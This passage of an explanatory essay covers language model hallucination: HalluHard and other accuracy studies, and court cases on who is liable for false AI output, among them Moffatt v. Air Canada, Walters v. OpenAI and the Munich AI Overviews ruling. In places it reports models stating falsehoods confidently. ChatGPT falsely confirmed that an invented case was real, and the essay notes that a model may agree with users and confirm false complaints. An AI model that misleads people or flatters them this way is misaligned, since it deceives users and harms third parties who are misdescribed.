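Models can also ignore a passage that contains the right answer. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 passages, one of which answered the question. The model answered correctly 75.8% of the time when that passage came first and 53.8% when it came tenth, slightly worse than its 56.1% with no passages. Newer models handle long prompts much better.

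A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. In another 2023 study, Liu and two colleagues had people check the citations of four search engines that wrote their own answers. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more useful tended to have worse citations.

### HalluHard

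In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on harder questions and checked the models' citations against full sources. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

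For the three subjects with citations, the checking program takes five claims from each answer. It searches up to five times per claim, downloads web pages and PDF files, and selects the relevant passages. A judge model then checks whether the cited source exists, with the right details, and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. SAFE, the earlier checker, uses only the short extracts on a search results page, so it can miss evidence deep inside a document.

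In one of their examples, a model correctly cited the paper on the SimpleQA test but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the test's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so there the judge looks for software packages and functions that do not exist. One invention is enough to count the whole answer as a hallucination. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the other subjects and all 200 in programming. These are the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search:

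| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The widely quoted figure of about 30% for the best model with search is an average for Opus 4.5 that combines a per-claim rate in three subjects with a per-answer rate in programming. In those three subjects alone, search cut the per-claim rate from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

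Search appeared to raise the hallucination rate in two cases, by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 on law and 3.3 for Opus on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers, so differences of that size could easily be chance. Claude Fable 5 reportedly also did worse on HalluHard with search, but that model came out after the paper, so the reports do not conflict with these results. For the two models in the paper, search helped a great deal on average but not reliably in every subject.

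A rate of 30% can also include true statements, because HalluHard counts a statement as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't contain it. Without search, a model has to recall which document states each fact, which is harder than recalling the fact. This helps explain why the rates are so much higher than the 4.5% of claims with errors that OpenAI measured for GPT-5 on ChatGPT traffic. HalluHard's questions are also much harder than typical requests.

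### Real sources, unsupported claims

Search mostly fixed invented references. On research questions, the share of claims whose reference failed the check fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Subtracting these shares from the overall rates gives the claims that cited a real source which didn't support them:

| Model, research questions | Reference wrong or invented | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported |
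|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With or without search, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims cited a real source that did not support them. This error is harder for readers to notice than an invented paper, because the link works and the title fits the topic.

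Fan and colleagues suggest that the type of source explains much of the difference between the models. GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Opus cited many more encyclopedias, whose text it could read. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier for a model to read, even though a lawyer or doctor might prefer the original.

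The judge is also less reliable on this second check. On just over 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about references but 87.9% of decisions about content, where the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Disagreement on about one claim in eight is too small to explain a rate of 46%, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

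In the subjects with citations, errors became more common in later answers. The prompt for each reply includes the whole conversation, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. A user who spots a bad reference may therefore want to start a new conversation, since correcting it leaves the original in the prompt. In programming, errors became less common in later answers, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed to a single function or bug.

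Larger and newer models generally did better within each family. Without search, the average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 without thinking and 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without thinking. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than these, so their rates are probably lower.

### The same question every day

HalluHard's conversations record how models answered at one point in time, whereas the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

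Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claim behind the sensitive political questions. That is better than NewsGuard's 2025 result would suggest, although the two tests used different claims. The most consequential errors involved context, with some chatbots presenting old figures or policies as current and several applying a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations. A search can produce either error, because old pages stay online and official sites publish rules that apply only in England.

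Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. A chatbot can be wrong one day and right the next, possibly because of random sampling, different search results or unannounced updates to the model. A single test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot answers an important question reliably. If it gets the answer wrong one day in ten, one check has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, while daily checks for ten days have a 65% chance of catching at least one error.

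### Whether search makes memory unimportant

Some people argue that a model with search no longer needs to remember many facts, and results on short-question tests support them. With search, GPT-5's thinking version answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions. An index is also easier to update than a model, as Lewis and colleagues showed with the political offices.

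Cost is becoming a weaker reason not to look up every statement in a long text. In HalluHard, the searches needed to check about 120 claims cost roughly $0.11. At that rate, the searches for a 50-claim text would cost less than five cents, not counting the judge model. People are far slower. HalluHard's two annotators needed around ten hours for their claims, or about five minutes per claim, because they first had to understand the papers.

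The reply is stronger as an argument about reading, because looking up a claim settles it only if the system reads the source correctly. GPT-5.2's results on research papers show how often it misread real sources. If a judge as accurate as HalluHard's checked 50 claims, people would disagree with about six of its verdicts on content. On difficult material, no published checker comes close to the 99.8% accuracy needed for a text of this length to usually be free of error.

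Memory also affects the search. A model uses what it learned in training to choose the query, recognise that a page is about a different person, and discount an implausible source. It also has to recognise when it needs to search. Fan and colleagues tested a related ability with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models often declined the questions about invented items but tended to guess about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that real items leave enough traces in the training text to prompt a guess. If models decide when to search in the same way, they will skip the search most often for things that rarely appear in their training text. Developers can avoid this by making the model search for every name and date in a text, however confident it seems.

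## What deployers are responsible for

Training, detection and retrieval all leave some false statements in the text, so whoever deploys a model has to decide where errors are acceptable and who will catch them elsewhere. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it did not support any use that requires the text to be true. The model card, a short document about the model's intended uses and limits, explains that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction", as quoted by Hugging Face. OpenAI also advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployers first studied the biases relevant to their use.

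In a notice published with the code, OpenAI told users to evaluate GPT-2 carefully for their own purpose, especially where reliability matters. OpenAI already had evidence that readers might not notice the model's errors. It reported that people in a survey by Cornell University researchers gave text from the largest GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10.

### From exclusion to a duty to check

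Developers now sell models for the kind of work the GPT-2 card excluded, and their terms make the user responsible for checking the result. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use warn that output may be inaccurate and tell users not to rely on it as their only source of facts. Users must also evaluate the output, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy is stricter about consumer products in fields such as law, medicine and journalism. For these products, a qualified professional must review the output before anyone publishes or acts on it, and the deployer must disclose the use of AI.

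Terms like these help only if people use the model as the developer expects. In November 2022 Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, and advertised that it could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Meta also warned on the website that the model could hallucinate and that nobody should follow its advice without verification. Users soon posted examples of its output, including fluent articles on absurd subjects, such as the history of bears in space, and made-up papers credited to real scientists. Meta closed the demo after three days. The warning was accurate, but it contradicted the advertised purpose, since someone who has to verify every sentence of an encyclopedia article gains little from having a model write it.

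In Google's case, the problem was that anyone could use its Gemma models through AI Studio, a website for software developers. In 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, complained that Gemma had invented a criminal accusation against her and supplied links to news articles that did not support it. Google replied that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions. It removed the model from AI Studio but kept it available to developers through a programming interface. This at least made it harder for the public to ask Gemma about real people, which a written statement of intended use had not prevented.

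### A customer relies on a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided whether the airline had to compensate a customer who relied on its chatbot's incorrect information. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot indicated that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page explaining that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel, but Moffatt did not open it.

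Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares. Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, as Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports. The tribunal rejected this and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

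The correct page was one click away, but the tribunal did not expect a customer to check one part of a company's website against another. It also dismissed a defence based on the airline's contract terms because Air Canada had not submitted them, so a company that submits a clear contract might do better. As Business Law Today points out, the small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot probably did not use a modern language model, since ChatGPT only came out at the end of that month. But the tribunal's reasoning concerns what the company told its customer, so it would apply whatever software wrote the answer.

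### A reader who did not believe it

A Georgia court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where the only known reader soon discovered the error. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. According to Walters, it then fabricated the full text of the complaint, with the wrong case number.

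Riehl had good reasons to doubt the accusation. He was on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots hallucinate, and had seen OpenAI's warnings. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, and did not publish it.

Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, on three separate grounds listed in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts, and Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have done so. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood) and could not recover damages.

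Under the ruling, OpenAI's warnings carry some weight but are not a complete defence. Riehl knew an unusual amount about the subject. If an employer had asked ChatGPT about Walters, believed the answer and refused to hire him, the first and third grounds would have been much weaker. Walters would still have had to prove fault, which is difficult when a developer can show that it works to reduce errors and warns users about them.

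### Google's AI Overviews in court

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that an answer in Google's AI Overviews can be Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). AI Overviews are short answers that a model writes from web pages and that appear above the ordinary search results. The claimants were a German publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps, false invoices and frequent name changes. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

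The model had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source listed under the overview was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained by letter, email and Google's online form on February 2, but eight days later a search still produced similar text.

German law treats ordinary search engines leniently. An operator has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it cannot investigate millions of pages written by strangers. The Munich judges gave several reasons for not extending this rule to AI Overviews:

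1. The overview was in the system's own words and had its own structure, including advice that none of the linked pages contained.
2. It made claims found in none of those pages, above all the connection to the other companies.
3. Google could compare the overview with its sources without contacting anyone.
4. People can use a search engine without AI Overviews, so stricter duties would not make the web unusable.
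5. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would answer for the rest.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who makes it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, which many people read without the article. The judges also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

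The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that Google had to prove the seriously damaging factual claims, and that complaints on review sites were not enough. The court did not prohibit the claim of a link to a debt collection agency, because it did not consider the claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

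Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It has also said the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it does not help a company that inaccurate overviews describe as fraudulent. There seems to be no decision on the appeal yet, and the order is a preliminary injunction, so higher courts may still change the result.

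### Other German decisions

Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case over AI Overviews that had recommended cheaper imitations of a company's perfumes and linked to the sellers. The judges found that users would see this as a way of presenting search results, not as Google advertising its own goods. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, suggests that they are compatible. The perfume texts stayed close to their sources and gave a link for each statement, while the Munich texts added accusations. The cases also involved different laws, one on trademark use and the other on false accusations.

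The firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that treating every generated answer as the company's own statement would greatly increase liability and encourage companies to block too much. It also cites the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat everything a model generates as authored by its provider. The second argument is weaker because a code about transparency was not meant to settle who is liable for a false accusation.

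A court in Aachen followed the Munich court on September 24, 2026, in a case about AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction and suspension to a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. The doctor reported the error on the day he learned of it. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter did not help either. The court prohibited the statements less than four weeks after the doctor's first report.

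The Aachen judges remarked that Google would have found that the statements were false if it had asked its own AI about the doctor's objections. This is plausible, because models often identify an error when asked about it separately. However, a model that tends to agree with users may also confirm a false complaint, so checking the sources is a better test than asking the model.

### How far a warning shifts responsibility

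The argument for relying on warnings is largely that only the user knows what the text is for. No developer can guarantee that every answer is true, so full liability for each error could make some services impossible to offer. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could remove AI Overviews from German search results, whereas a chatbot company has nothing to offer without generated answers. Such a company might leave Germany.

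But a false statement often harms someone other than the user. The Munich publishers had not agreed to any terms and could not control whether readers checked the links. The company that runs the service chooses the model, the sources and the layout, and it earns money by sparing users the work of checking. A general warning also leaves readers with too much to check. If 1% of claims are wrong, a reader has to check about 100 to find one error, and most people will stop long before that.

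The courts also applied different tests because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters wanted damages, which required proof of fault, while the German claimants wanted Google to stop displaying false statements, which they could demand without showing that it had been careless. A warning can help show that a company took care, but it does little to justify continuing to display a falsehood after the victim has reported it.

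A warning therefore counts most when the user is a professional who knows the risk and has time to check. It should count for little when a customer asks a company about its own rules, because the company is where the customer would naturally check them. It should count least when a third party has already complained. Even the Munich judges did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone reported it, because the publishers had already reported theirs. A duty to investigate promptly after a complaint would be a workable compromise, though it comes too late for someone who loses a job or a contract first.

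### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A shop that offers a chatbot under its own brand can be both the chatbot's provider and its deployer, even if it built the chatbot on someone else's model.

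Since August 2, 2026, deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the date for this disclosure duty.

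This duty concerns where a text came from, not whether it is true. A news site could label GPT-2's unicorn story as AI-generated and leave every invented quotation in place. It could also have an editor read the story, accept responsibility and publish it without a label. This exemption still has some value because it gives readers and courts a person or company to hold responsible. But the Act gives the victim of a false statement little direct help. The Munich judges noted that under the Act a victim can only complain to a supervisory authority, and they decided the case under ordinary German civil law.

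The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data about living people to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever decides why and how to process the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase, without delay, any data that are inaccurate given the purpose of the processing. The regulation does not give companies this protection, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

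The GDPR's accuracy principle is hard to apply to language models because a false date may not exist as a record that anyone can edit. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint about ChatGPT repeatedly giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block such answers but could not correct the date. The following month, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warning users about unreliable output is helpful but does not satisfy the principle.

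A deployer's duties depend on what a system is used for, even when the underlying model is the same. In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator contrasted a model that helps game designers invent storylines with one that summarises customer complaints. Only the second needs to be accurate, because staff will act on what it writes about real customers.

### Invented citations in professional work

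Courts hold lawyers responsible for everything in the documents they sign, including text from a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine after two lawyers submitted a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and had received a false confirmation.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material in filings, most of it citations. By spring 2026 it contained more than 1,000 decisions from around the world, many involving people who represented themselves. The database covers only cases that courts noticed and wrote about, so it misses inventions that nobody caught. It also cannot show whether models are getting worse, because far more people now use them for legal work. The newest models rarely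 invent references, but many people use older or cheaper models, and decisions often appear months after the filing.

Courts have increased penalties for fabricated citations because small fines did not seem to deter lawyers. In 2025 a federal judge in Alabama called fines insufficient and removed three lawyers from a case. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from the same year, two law firms had to pay about $31,000. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. The lawyers had used specialised legal software as well as a general chatbot. The retired judge who handled the dispute wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the cases.

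Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that penalises jobseekers. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book that does not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The government department said that the recommendations had not changed, but readers of the original could not have used its references to check whether they were sound.

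### What deployers can do

Limiting what a system may write is the most dependable measure where a fixed answer exists. An airline chatbot can recognize a question about bereavement fares and display the official policy word for word. This would have prevented Moffatt's problem if the software had picked the right page. The makers of story generators likewise rely on users treating the output as fiction. Gemma's case shows, however, that the software must enforce the limit. Doing so also blocks every useful answer outside the permitted range.

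Warnings work better when they refer to a particular answer. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Some overreliance remained, and in practice these phrases can help only if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, which a notice at the bottom of every page cannot identify.

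Showing sources has the same weakness as a general warning, because few readers follow the links. A Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025 found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Links are still worth providing because they let the deployer, a journalist or anyone the error harmed find it. Displaying the relevant sentence from the source beside each claim should help more than a bare link, because a reader can then spot a mismatch without leaving the page, and because it would have been hard to find such a sentence for claims like the Munich accusations.

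Human review works only if the reviewer looks up the claims. In *Lacey*, an experienced judge almost believed a fluent brief, and Deloitte's own review missed fabricated references that looked plausible. HalluHard's annotators needed roughly five minutes per claim for difficult material. At that rate, checking a text with 50 claims takes more than four hours. A deployer without that much time can have people check the claims that could do the most damage, such as accusations, doses, prices and quotations, and use an automatic checker for the rest. The reviewer also needs authority to delay publication so that errors can be corrected first.

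A correction channel takes little effort compared with the harm it can prevent, but it has to reach someone who can act. Google first told the publishers that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used, and it turned down the doctor's request outright. Later overviews told readers not to confuse the publishers' shop with the dubious company, but the Munich judges still thought the error could recur because the system writes a new text for each search. After a complaint, a deployer therefore has to test several wordings of the question, many times each, as well as check that the original answer has gone.

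Testing a model on one's own prompts goes back to OpenAI's advice for GPT-2, and it remains the only way to learn how often a particular service is wrong. Published error rates come from other questions and settings. The number of tests matters more than people tend to expect. If the true share of wrong answers is $e$, then $n$ independent tests find no error with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

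$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Answers tested, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A service that gives 10,000 answers a day could pass 300 tests without a mistake and still give about 100 wrong answers daily. This calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask and that the checker never misses an error. Deliberately hard questions are also useful, although they can't be used to estimate the average error rate. The German cases suggest testing names that resemble other names, and Moffatt's case suggests testing questions to which the company's answer is no. A deployer also has to repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model or the search index changes.
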